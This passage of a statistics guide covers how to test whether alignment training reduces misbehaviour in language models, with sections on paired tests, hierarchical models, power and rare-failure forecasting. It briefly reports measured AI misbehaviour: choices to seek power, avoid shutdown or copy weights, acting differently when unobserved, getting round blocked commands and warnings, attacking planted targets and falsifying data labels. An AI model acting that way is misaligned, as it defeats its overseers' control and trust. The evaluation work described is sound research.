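When each scenario has a single yes-or-no result, the sign test is the same as the exact McNemar test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of Yiddish language models, uses it to compare two models on the same items, counting only those that one model got right and the other got wrong. Many tools switch to an approximation when this count is large, and *evalci* does so at 25.

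Using an approximation with too few scenarios can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the developer counts a scenario as failed if any run failed, so that failures fall from 6 to 2. With *b* scenarios that improved and *c* that got worse, the approximate standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*, which is 4.7 points here. The fall of 10 points is 2.1 standard errors and appears significant, even though it rests on the same four scenarios.

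Arawjo recommends calculating the interval with the Bonett-Price method, which adds one imaginary scenario that improved and one that got worse before applying the same formula. The resulting interval is −1.5 to 20.6 points, so the true change could be zero. Bowyer and colleagues had recommended a paired Bayesian method for small tests. In Arawjo's later simulations, the Bonett-Price interval had better coverage in the worst cases and was much faster to calculate, so it seems the better choice for yes-or-no results.

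Some statisticians consider the exact test too strict. The "mid-*p*" version, which Arawjo prefers, counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives a p-value of 0.0625 here. None of the defensible analyses gives a p-value below 0.05 for the fall, though most come close, so the evidence favours an improvement but does not establish one.

The conclusion is very different if the developer only asks whether training changed behaviour on these 40 scenarios. Two scenarios went from failing all five runs to failing none. If training had left every scenario's failure rate unchanged, each scenario's ten runs would be interchangeable between the two tests. Shuffling them at random would produce a difference as large as the observed one about once in 640,000 attempts. Training therefore almost certainly changed behaviour on at least some of these scenarios. However, the four scenarios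 can't rule out that training makes as many situations worse as better, and that the list happened to include only ones that improved.

The total can also stay stable while many individual verdicts change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest in which Claude Opus 5 had to reject flawed items. In one group of 18 items, the model rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the retest, but gave the same verdict on only 11. Four verdicts changed in one direction and three in the other, which gives a McNemar *p*-value of 1. The test compares totals, so a high *p*-value doesn't mean that the model behaved the same way on each item.

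All these tests assume the judge's verdicts are correct. Arawjo shows that this assumption can lead to a seriously wrong conclusion. Six judge models scored student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed substantially with those of human raters by the usual standard. A test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but a test on the human scores found no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. Correcting the judges' scores with 30 human-scored essays per topic raised *p* to 0.31.

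### Hierarchical models for groups of scenarios

Developers often want a rate for each topic, format or template as well as an overall rate. Dividing 40 scenarios among eight templates leaves five for each, so one failure moves a template's rate by 20 percentage points. Combining all 40 reduces this noise but hides differences between templates.

A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that each group has its own rate and that these rates come from a common distribution, whose centre and spread it estimates from the data. In a simple version, for group *j*:

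- failures in group *j* ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ)
- log-odds of *p*ⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ)

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of scenarios in the group, and μ and τ are the centre and spread of the groups' rates on the log-odds scale. The model moves each group's estimate towards the common centre, strongly if τ is small, because the groups are then alike, and only slightly if τ is large. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

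A simplified formula shows the effect:

adjusted rate = (*n* × group's own rate + *k* × overall rate) / (*n* + *k*)

The number *k* is larger when the groups are more alike. Suppose *k* is 10 and both failing scenarios come from one of the eight templates, as in the earlier example. The failing template's rate moves from 40% to 17%, and the others move from 0% to 3%. The adjusted rates usually predict results on new scenarios better than the raw rates do, because chance contributes more to extreme results in small groups.

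*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and its estimated success rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all items is about 78%, close to the reasoning rate, because there were more than five times as many reasoning items. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two rates, and its interval is wide because they differ so much.

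This example is a weak argument for the more complex method. Averaging the two domain scores also gives the midpoint, and with thousands of items the domain estimates hardly change. Two domains also provide very little information about the spread among domains in general, so the width of the overall interval must depend heavily on the prior.

The case for hierarchical models is stronger when groups are small. Luettgau and colleagues give a rule of thumb that conventional tests need at least 20 to 30 data points per group, and recommend hierarchical models below that. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of questions in related groups, even intervals based on clustered standard errors had poor coverage on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups came close to 95% coverage at every test size. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic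 AI Evaluation* found that, on an agentic test, estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data with a hierarchical model than with a bootstrap of whole groups. It uses the same software as Luettgau and colleagues, so it is not fully independent support.

The method mainly demands skill and checking. The researcher has to choose priors, simulate from them to check that they imply sensible results, and confirm that the fitting procedure has converged, for instance by checking that separate chains of random samples agree. The form of the model can also be wrong. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent yes-or-no draws would, especially in agentic tests, and that a model with an extra parameter for this variation fitted much better.

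A hierarchical model is useful when the developer wants to know how groups differ and there are perhaps five or more groups, most of them small or uneven in size. It isn't worth the trouble for estimating one overall rate from 40 unrelated scenarios.

Partial pooling can make a real failure in a safety test look like noise. In the earlier example where the only two scenarios with tools fail every run, the formula above would reduce their estimated failure rate from 100% to 21%. The method treats tool use as a group like any other, but a developer may have good reason to think it is different. Reports should therefore show the raw counts for each group beside the adjusted rates.

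### Testing many values at once

If alignment training has no effect on any of 20 values and the developer runs an independent test of each at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reporting only the values that improved would then present chance results as effects of training.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, *m*. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false finding but detects more real effects. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with 0.05/*m*, 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results by comparing the *i*-th smallest *p*-value with 0.05 × *i*/*m*.

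With five invented *p*-values, the methods give different answers:

| Value tested | *p*-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Fairness | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Privacy | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Openness to correction | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Caution | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction for multiple comparisons, four values show a significant improvement. Only honesty remains significant after Bonferroni correction, honesty and fairness after Holm, and all four after Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm suits a claim that training improved particular values, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad survey in which a few false findings would do little harm.

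Intervals also need to be wider. For about 95% confidence that ten independent intervals all contain their true values, each needs a 99.5% confidence level, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.80.

These corrections make it much harder for small tests to reach significance. With 20 *p*-values, the smallest must be below 0.0025, which the exact sign test can't reach unless at least ten scenarios change. Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when results are strongly correlated, as they often are for several models on the same scenarios. For tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method, which uses the correlations between the comparisons to set less strict limits.

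The result also depends on which tests count as one family. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* gives Holm-adjusted results for all 40 of its tests and for the 28 that the researchers had planned in writing before collecting the main data, so readers can see whether a finding depends on the choice of family. A developer who tests 20 values, drops 15 and corrects only for the remaining five has not fully corrected for multiple testing.

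Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all the groups together. Partial pooling does shrink extreme results, which are the most likely to be false. But this protection depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't cover benchmarks or analyses that the researcher tried and left out.

A strict correction for multiple tests is less appropriate when the developer is looking for harm. If training seems to have made the model worse on one value out of 20, with *p* = 0.01, the decline would not be significant after Holm's correction. The developer should still write new scenarios for that value and test it again, since missing a real side effect could be much worse than running a second test.

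### Showing that training had no effect

A result that isn't significant may mean that training had no effect or that the test was too small to detect one. In the worked case, the paired interval of −0.2 to 14.2 points includes zero, but it also includes a fall of 12 points, which would have eliminated the problem. Similarly, the three models' average scores on agentic tests in OpenAI's midtraining study did not differ significantly, but that alone doesn't show that the documents had no effect on agentic behaviour.

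An equivalence test can support the claim that any effect is too small to matter. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The researcher then tests whether the data reject a true difference at or beyond the margin in each direction. If both tests reject at the 0.05 level, the researcher can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin on both sides. The level is 90% because each side gets its own 5% test.

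With a margin of 3 points, the developer in the worked case can't claim that training made no difference, because the 90% interval for the fall is about 0.9 to 13.1 points. If a larger test found a fall of 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.2, the interval would be −1.5 to 2.5 points, and the developer could make that claim.

The margin has to suit the original rate. Three percentage points may be small when a model fails 12% of the time, but the same margin would allow a 1% failure rate to quadruple. A developer who only wants to show that training did no harm can test just one side by checking that any increase in the misalignment rate is smaller than the margin.

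Luettgau and colleagues suggest a different rule, under which two models perform equally if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can mislead with small samples, because they give wide intervals that can contain the other model's interval even when the true rates differ. For example, the Wilson interval is 1.4% to 16.5% for a model with 2 failures in 40 scenarios, and 8.3% to 12.0% for a model with 100 failures in 1,000. The second interval lies inside the first, so the models would count as equivalent under this rule, although the first model's true failure rate could be 2% and the second's 10%. A test of equivalence should use an interval for the difference between the two rates and a margin set in advance.

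An interval used to support a claim about a training method must also include the variation between training runs. In the earlier example with five seeds, the average misalignment rate was 9% with alignment training and 10% with unrelated data. The 90% interval for the difference, based on the variation between seeds, runs from about 4 points lower with alignment training to 2 points higher. With a margin of 3 points, the results from the ten models show neither that the method works nor that it has no effect.

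## How many scenarios, repeats and training runs are needed

In the worked case, the fall from 12% to 5% may well have been real, but the test was too small to establish it. The developer could have known this beforehand by calculating the test's power, which is the probability of a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which still means missing a real difference of that size one time in five.

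### Calculating the number of scenarios

Planning a comparison of two models takes four steps:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as the smallest fall in the misalignment rate that would justify the cost of the training.
2. Run a pilot in which both models respond to a few dozen scenarios, two or three times each.
3. Estimate from the pilot how much the difference between the models varies across scenarios, and how much each model's responses vary between runs.
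4. Calculate the number of scenarios that gives the desired power.

The difference in step 1 should not come from the pilot, because a small pilot that happens to show a large fall would lead the developer to plan too small a test.

Miller gives the formula for step 4:

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*B* + *W*₁/*R*₁ + *W*₂/*R*₂) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference that matters, and *B* is the variance across scenarios of the true difference between the models. *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two models' within-scenario variances, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are their numbers of runs per scenario. The constants come from the normal curve. An observed difference is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

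In the worked case, *B* is 0.0515, *W* is 0.015 before training and 0 after it, and each scenario has five runs. The total variance is 0.0515 + 0.015/5 = 0.0545, so detecting a 7-point fall requires 7.85 × 0.0545 / 0.07², or about 88 scenarios. With only 40, the smallest fall the developer could detect with 80% power was about 10 points, which is most of the original 12%.

| Fall to detect | Scenarios needed, with the variance of the worked case | Scenarios needed, if every change is from always failing to never failing |
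|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,070 | 385 |
| 3 points | 475 | 254 |
| 5 points | 171 | 150 |
| 7 points | 88 | 105 |
| 10 points | 43 | 71 |

The columns differ because the variance depends on how training changes the results on each scenario. If training only fixes failures, a small fall means that few results changed, so the differences vary little. The middle column instead keeps the variance at 0.0545 throughout, which for small falls would be right if training improved the results on some scenarios and worsened them on others. Both columns assume independent scenarios, a correct judge and a paired analysis of one particular pair of models.

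The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which is risky when few scenarios change. The exact sign test needs at least six changes in the same direction. If a tenth of the scenarios change, as in the worked case, and none get worse, a list of 88 scenarios will include six or more changes about 88% of the time, so a list of that length is enough for the sign test too.

A bigger problem is that the variance estimate comes from only four changed scenarios. If one more scenario had gone from always failing to never failing, the formula would have given 122 scenarios for a 7-point fall, and with one fewer it would have given 51. It is therefore sensible to plan for more scenarios than the formula gives.

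A pilot benefits more from extra scenarios than from extra runs. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half their coding problems to predict the correlation between runs on the other half. The average error was about 0.1, and using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08.

Without a pilot, researchers can plan for a conventional effect size. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) does this for a comparison of chatbots with and without an added safety layer. Its minimum effect was a Cohen's *h* of 0.20, which corresponds to a change from 50% to 60% or from 5% to about 10%. Detecting this effect with 80% power required 197 conversations per model.

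It is safer for the developer to treat the first 40 scenarios, which gave *p* = 0.06, as a pilot and write 88 new ones than to add 48 to the original set. Extending a test because it narrowly missed significance makes a false positive more likely. If training had no effect and the developer always extended after a non-significant result, the false-positive rate would rise from 5% to about 8%.

### Dividing a budget between scenarios and repeats

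Under a fixed budget, every repeat takes money away from new scenarios. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per scenario that gives the smallest standard error:

*R** = √((*W* × cost of a scenario) / (*B* × cost of a run))

The cost of a scenario covers writing and checking it. In a comparison of two models, *W* is the sum of their within-scenario variances, and a run means one response from each model. The next table applies the formula to the variances from the worked case and uses invented prices.

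| | Chat prompts | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a scenario | $1 | $300 |
| Cost of a run, both models | $0.02 | $30 |
| Best number of runs | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Total budget | $200 | $20,000 |
| With 1 run each | 196 scenarios, standard error 1.8 points | 60 scenarios, 3.3 points |
| Near the best number | 4 runs, 185 scenarios, 1.7 points | 2 runs, 55 scenarios, 3.3 points |
| With far too many runs | 20 runs, 142 scenarios, 1.9 points | 10 runs, 33 scenarios, 4.0 points |

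The two costs affect the best number of repeats only through their ratio. A chat scenario costs as much as 50 runs, so a few repeats add little to the total. An agentic scenario costs much more overall but only as much as 10 of its own runs, so repeats take up a larger share of the budget. Agentic tasks may also vary more from run to run. If *W* were equal to *B*, the best number of repeats for an agentic scenario would be about 3.

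The standard error changes little near the best number of runs per problem, so rough cost estimates are good enough. On Zhou and colleagues' coding test, repeats become worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs do, and five runs per problem are best when it costs as much as about 88. Choosing five runs makes the interval 9% wider than necessary if problems cost a tenth of that, and 1.3% wider if they cost ten times as much. Zhou and colleagues call the formula illustrative, since real costs differ between problems and models.

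If the developer can't get more scenarios, they can only add repeats, and how much those help depends on the variances. In an example based on one of Miller's, with 198 questions and much variation between runs, going from one run to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7. In the worked case, even unlimited runs of the 40 scenarios would only reduce the smallest detectable difference from 10.3 points to 10.1.

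### Scenarios from the same template

The cheapest way to reach 88 scenarios is to have a language model write variations on a few templates. But if a model fails one variation, it is more likely to fail the others, so each adds less information than an independent scenario. With *m* scenarios per template and a correlation ρ between scenarios of the same template:

effective number of scenarios = total number / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

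Suppose ρ is 0.25 and the developer has 8 templates. Five variations of each template give 40 scenarios, which are equivalent to 20 independent ones. Eleven variations of each give 88 scenarios, equivalent to about 25 independent ones, and a hundred of each give 800, equivalent to about 31. The limit is 32 however many variations the developer adds, and it would be 4 with a single template. To get the equivalent of 88 independent scenarios with five variations per template, the developer would need about 36 templates.

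The correlation isn't always high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one printed example, the probability for a small Llama model went from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. This was the most harmful of the 25 versions, so it is weak evidence about a typical rewording, but it shows that variations can be worth including. A pilot with several variations of each template can measure the correlation. If the pilot uses only part of an existing test, Miller recommends drawing whole groups of related questions to capture how they vary together.

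### When the model never fails

Suppose the developer trains the model further, and it passes all 200 runs of the 40 scenarios. The upper 95% bound on its misalignment rate is the rate at which a perfect score would still happen 5% of the time. For *N* independent scenarios:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

This is roughly 3/*N*. For 40 scenarios, it is 7.2%, which is higher than the 5% the model scored before the extra training. So even a perfect score would not show that the extra training helped. A bound below 1% takes 299 scenarios without a failure, and a bound below 0.1% takes 2,995. (These bounds are one-sided. The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval for 0 in 40 is 8.8%.)

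Treating the 200 runs as independent would give a bound of 1.5%, but that is correct only if every scenario has the same failure rate. A test with no failures can't show whether the rates are equal, but the 7.2% bound holds even if they differ.

A low bound on the failure rate is less reassuring when more people use the model. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of queries (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026), so a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million queries.

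Zero failures are also a poor basis for comparing two models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 responses each, the original and fine-tuned models typically made no mistakes. This puts both failure rates below about 0.15% but doesn't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Confirming that it did took a few hundred thousand responses.

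### Forecasting rare failures from a smaller test

Several teams have tried to estimate such rates without collecting hundreds of thousands of responses. One approach exploits the differences in how close scenarios come to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability *p* that a model's response to each query shows the unwanted behaviour. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and looked at the ten highest scores in the test. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in an almost straight line as the score rises, and they extended this line to much larger numbers of queries.

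Suppose the worst query in 100 fails 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. The line then predicts a failure rate of about 5% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore expect some queries in a large deployment to fail far more often than any in the test, where no query failed more than 1% of the time.

Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Its forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That share was 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

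They also tested misaligned actions, using 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. Estimates of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the smaller test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

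The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test and that the test and the deployment draw queries from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be much too low when the deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test lacks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested. They suggest fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error on these prompts by a factor of 3.2 in a small model. Such training might also teach a model to lower its scores without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

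Other methods estimate the failure rate on a given prompt by making failures more common. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to produce an unsafe version, sample from that, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely from the original model, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

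Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the worst case on unseen queries, with good results. However, they split their 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every request must have had versions on both sides of the split. This was an easier test than forecasting for new requests.

Reichherzer and colleagues' method is useful for comparing a model before and after training. It reverses the change that fine-tuning made to each next-token probability, and keeps going past the original model until failures are common. It then estimates the failure rates of the original and fine-tuned models from a single batch of about 1,000 labelled responses. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates, some of which were as low as about 1 in 100,000.

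These methods need access to the model's weights or token probabilities, and they can miss kinds of failure that their unsafe version doesn't produce. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a similar method, gives the example of a model that can produce two insults. If the unsafe version makes only one of them more common, the forecast will leave out the other. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using an unsafe version by sampling from the original model and shifting effort towards partial responses that seem likely to end in failure.

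Developers with access to real conversations have a more direct option, which is to remove the last response from each conversation and have a new model write it again. OpenAI did this with past ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), using about 1.3 million of them to predict the rates of 20 unwanted behaviours. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or about 7, but the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), found that these forecasts were better than ones from deliberately difficult conversations. The method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

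This is the best evidence that a test can predict rates in ordinary use, because OpenAI checked the forecasts after release and had registered one set of them in advance. The method works because recent conversations resemble future ones. These forecasts give much less support to a claim that alignment training generalises to new kinds of situation, since they all depend on the test already containing the kinds of situation that matter.

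### How many training runs

A claim about a training method also needs several training runs, and the number depends on how much models from the same recipe differ. In the earlier example with five seeds per recipe, the standard deviation was 3.1 points with alignment training and 2.1 with unrelated data. If these figures are right, 80% power requires the following numbers of runs, allowing for the extra uncertainty of small samples:

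| Difference between the recipes | Training runs of each recipe |
|---|---|
| 7 points | 4 |
| 5 points | 6 |
| 3 points | 14 |

These numbers apply to a fixed list of scenarios. If the claim also covers new scenarios, the two kinds of error add up, so the test needs more scenarios and more training runs. With the variances from the worked example, 150 scenarios and six runs of each recipe would be about enough to detect a 7-point difference.

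The control needs repeating too. With six training runs in total, comparing three runs of each recipe gives a standard error of 2.2 points from the choice of seeds, while comparing five runs with alignment training to one control run gives 2.5.

In published work, the number of seeds often seems to depend on the compute available. Schwarzer and Niekum used 10 seeds for their method and 5 for each alternative in their main language-model experiment. In a simulated-grid experiment that needed much less compute, they used 30 and 10. When repeating a full run would take too much compute, a developer can repeat only the last stage, as Baines and colleagues did, or repeat the whole recipe on a smaller model to roughly estimate the spread. The second option assumes that results vary as much between runs for large models as for small ones.

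With one training run, the developer can describe the finished model and say that the method can produce such a model. To claim that the method works better than another, the developer needs a difference well beyond the usual spread between runs. If models from each recipe vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, two single models have to differ by more than 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall from 68% to 5% in one model after model spec midtraining would easily exceed that threshold, but a gap of 3 or 4 points would not.

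Two runs of each recipe are only slightly better than one if the developer has no other information about the spread between runs. Two runs give such a poor estimate of the spread that the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The multiplier is 2.8 with three runs of each recipe and 2.3 with five.

### What the published rules of thumb answer

Several papers recommend a number of runs or scenarios. The numbers look inconsistent, but they answer different questions.

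| Rule | Source | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs per prompt | Larsen | Will the most common label for this prompt stay the same? |
| 10 re-runs of the test | Gautam and colleagues | Will the average on these scenarios stay the same? |
| 2 or 3 runs in a pilot | Zhou and colleagues | How much do runs and problems each vary? |
| A few hundred data points | Bowyer and colleagues | Is the usual interval formula safe to use? |
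| 1,000 questions | Miller | Can the test detect a 3-point difference between two models? |

Larsen's rule depends on the temperature. One run was enough to match the majority label from five runs more than 97% of the time at temperature 0, and three runs were enough at 0.3, but three runs were too few at 0.7 and above. The rule is also poorly suited to measuring a misalignment rate, because a majority label leaves out failures that occur in fewer than half of the runs.

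The figure of a few hundred comes from the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper and concerns the accuracy of an interval, not its width. A test with 300 scenarios can have an accurate interval that is still too wide to support a conclusion. With the variance of the worked case, the test would have 80% power only for differences of about 3.8 points or more.

Miller's figure comes from the same formula that gave 88 scenarios for the worked case. It is larger because he wants to detect a smaller difference and assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Under those assumptions, the difference between the models' scores has a variance of 1/12, about one and a half times that of the worked case, so the formula gives about 727 questions. Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 and gets 969, which he rounds up to 1,000. An alignment test in which most scenarios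 never produce a failure will usually have a lower variance, so 1,000 is a cautious default for a developer who hasn't run a pilot.

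## What to report and how to check a published claim

A developer who has planned enough scenarios and runs still has to publish enough detail for others to check the result. In the worked case, a reader who sees only "misalignment fell from 12% to 5%" can't tell that just 4 of the 40 scenarios changed.

### The reporting list

Each item in this list lets a reader look for a particular error.

| What to report | Error it can expose |
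|---|---|
| How the held-out scenarios differ from the training data, and who or what wrote both | The test consists of near-copies of the training data |
| How often the team scored models on them, and what it decided from the scores | The reported score is the luckiest of many |
| Numbers of scenarios, templates and runs | The developer counted repeats or variations as independent scenarios |
| Number of training runs, and any control models | One run went well by chance, or any extra training would have helped |
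| What the error bars cover, and their confidence level | The bars leave out the largest source of error |
| The judge, its instructions and its measured error on each model's responses | Training changed the style that the judge reacts to, not the behaviour |
| Temperature, reasoning effort, system prompt and software | The two scores come from different conditions |
| Exact model versions and test dates | The model or the judge changed between tests |
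| Every benchmark tried, including those that got worse | The developer published only the successes |
| How often the model recognised the test | The model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test |

Most of these can be reported in a sentence or a number. Raw counts are better than percentages, because 0% means little without the number of scenarios tested.

### Scenario-level results and a fixed analysis

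Readers can't calculate the right standard error from totals alone. In the worked case, the untrained model failed 24 of 200 responses, and the clustered standard error was 4.9 points because most of the failures came from four scenarios. If the model had failed once in each of 24 scenarios, the total would be the same but the clustered standard error would be 1.6 points.

Keller and colleagues give a real example from a standard reasoning benchmark. A group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables and on questions about logical validity. On the table questions, their results varied less from run to run but more from question to question.

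A developer can avoid this ambiguity by releasing a file with one row per response. Each row needs the model version, the training seed, the run number, the judge's verdict, and identifiers for the scenario and its template. With this file, a reader can cluster the runs, pair the two tests and count how many scenarios changed. The file doesn't have to include the scenario text.

A developer who chooses an analysis after seeing the results can usually find a favourable one. The same fall from 12% to 5% gave *p*-values from 0.01 to 0.24 depending on the analysis. Preregistration, which means fixing the analysis in advance, addresses this. The written plan should name the main comparison, the scenarios, the number of runs, the significance test and the rule for excluding broken or irrelevant responses. The developer can still run other analyses, but should label them as exploratory.

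Few evaluators seem to publish such plans. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered public records on 635 benchmarks and found no link to a preregistration for any. Their sources may have had no place to record one, so the true number of preregistered benchmarks could be somewhat higher.

### What the error bars mean

Charts of AI results often show bars that extend one standard error on either side of the score. With a large sample, such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo argues that readers still treat the shorter bar as almost certain to contain the true value, and take two bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference.

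If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the *p*-value for the difference is about 0.16. If their 95% bars just touch, it is about 0.006. So a gap between one-standard-error bars can easily be due to chance, and a difference can be significant even when the 95% bars overlap slightly. A confidence interval for the difference avoids both mistakes.

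The worked case looks very different depending on which bars the developer draws:

| Bars on the chart | Before training (12%) | After training (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error, all 200 responses pooled | 9.7% to 14.3% | 3.5% to 6.5% |
| One standard error, clustered by scenario | 7.1% to 16.9% | 1.5% to 8.5% |
| 95% interval, by scenario | About 5% to 25% | 1.4% to 16.5% |

Only the pooled bars show a clear gap, and they are the wrong ones for a claim about new scenarios.

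Many published error bars aren't clearly labelled. Arawjo found that Google DeepMind had reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system, and that Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, gave a "±" without explaining it. Anthropic had labelled some bars "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could describe either standard errors or intervals. Taken literally, the label means that Anthropic resampled the runs of each problem but kept the list of problems fixed, so the bars would leave out the error from the choice of problems. The only report Arawjo had seen with 95% intervals as error bars was from the evaluator METR.

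Even a 95% interval is hard to interpret unless the developer states what could have varied. The next table gives the standard error of the 5% score for four possible answers to that question. The variation between training runs comes from the earlier example with five seeds.

| What could have varied | One standard error | What the score then describes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0 points, since no scenario had mixed results | This model on these 40 scenarios |
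| Scenarios and runs | 3.5 points | This model on similar scenarios |
| Training seed | 3.1 points | The training recipe on these 40 scenarios |
| Training seed, scenarios and runs | About 4.7 points | The training recipe on similar scenarios |

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes that reports on language models that write software should include, at minimum, the score, its spread between runs, the confidence interval, the sampling procedure, the model version, the settings, the prompts and the number of tokens used. In Ortin's example report, a small Gemini model solved an average of 93.4% of 164 programming problems over 30 full passes, with a 95% confidence interval of 92.9% to 93.8%.

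Ortin explains that this interval covers only repeated passes over the same 164 problems, but the reporting table has no entry for this information. We can estimate the interval for new problems from the 1.1-point standard deviation between passes. The within-problem variance *W* is 164 × 0.011², or 0.020, and the between-problem variance *B* is 0.934 × 0.066 − 0.020, or about 0.042. This gives a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval of about 90% to 97%, nearly eight times as wide as the published one.

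### What a system card discloses

Developers publish most of their alignment results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it gives much more detail about sample size for some tests than for others.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sample size given in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
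| Tries to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% | None |
| Works around a warning | 64% | 19% | None |
| Attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% | None |
| Severe misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 73 flags | 34 flags | 54,218 tasks for each model |
| Falsifies data labels (Apollo Research) | 36 runs | 17 runs | 100 runs for Sol, 10,000 for Astra |
| Attacks outside software suppliers (UK AISI) | – | 60 samples, or 2 with a clearer ban | 499, or 500 with the ban |

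OpenAI is fairly open about how much the tests differed from the training data. It built the first two tests after Astra finished training. It built the planted-target test after earlier models misbehaved in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI did not create training tasks to match that test, although training did penalise cheating elsewhere. It clarified these points in a revision six days after publication.

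The missing sample sizes matter more for some results than for others. A fall from 64% to 19% would be hard to explain by chance even with 40 independent scenarios, but a fall from 5% to 0% on 40 scenarios could be a change from two failures to none, which chance could explain. A score of 0% on the planted-target test gives an upper bound on the true rate of about 10% with 30 independent tasks and 0.1% with 3,000. OpenAI warns that the test used only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

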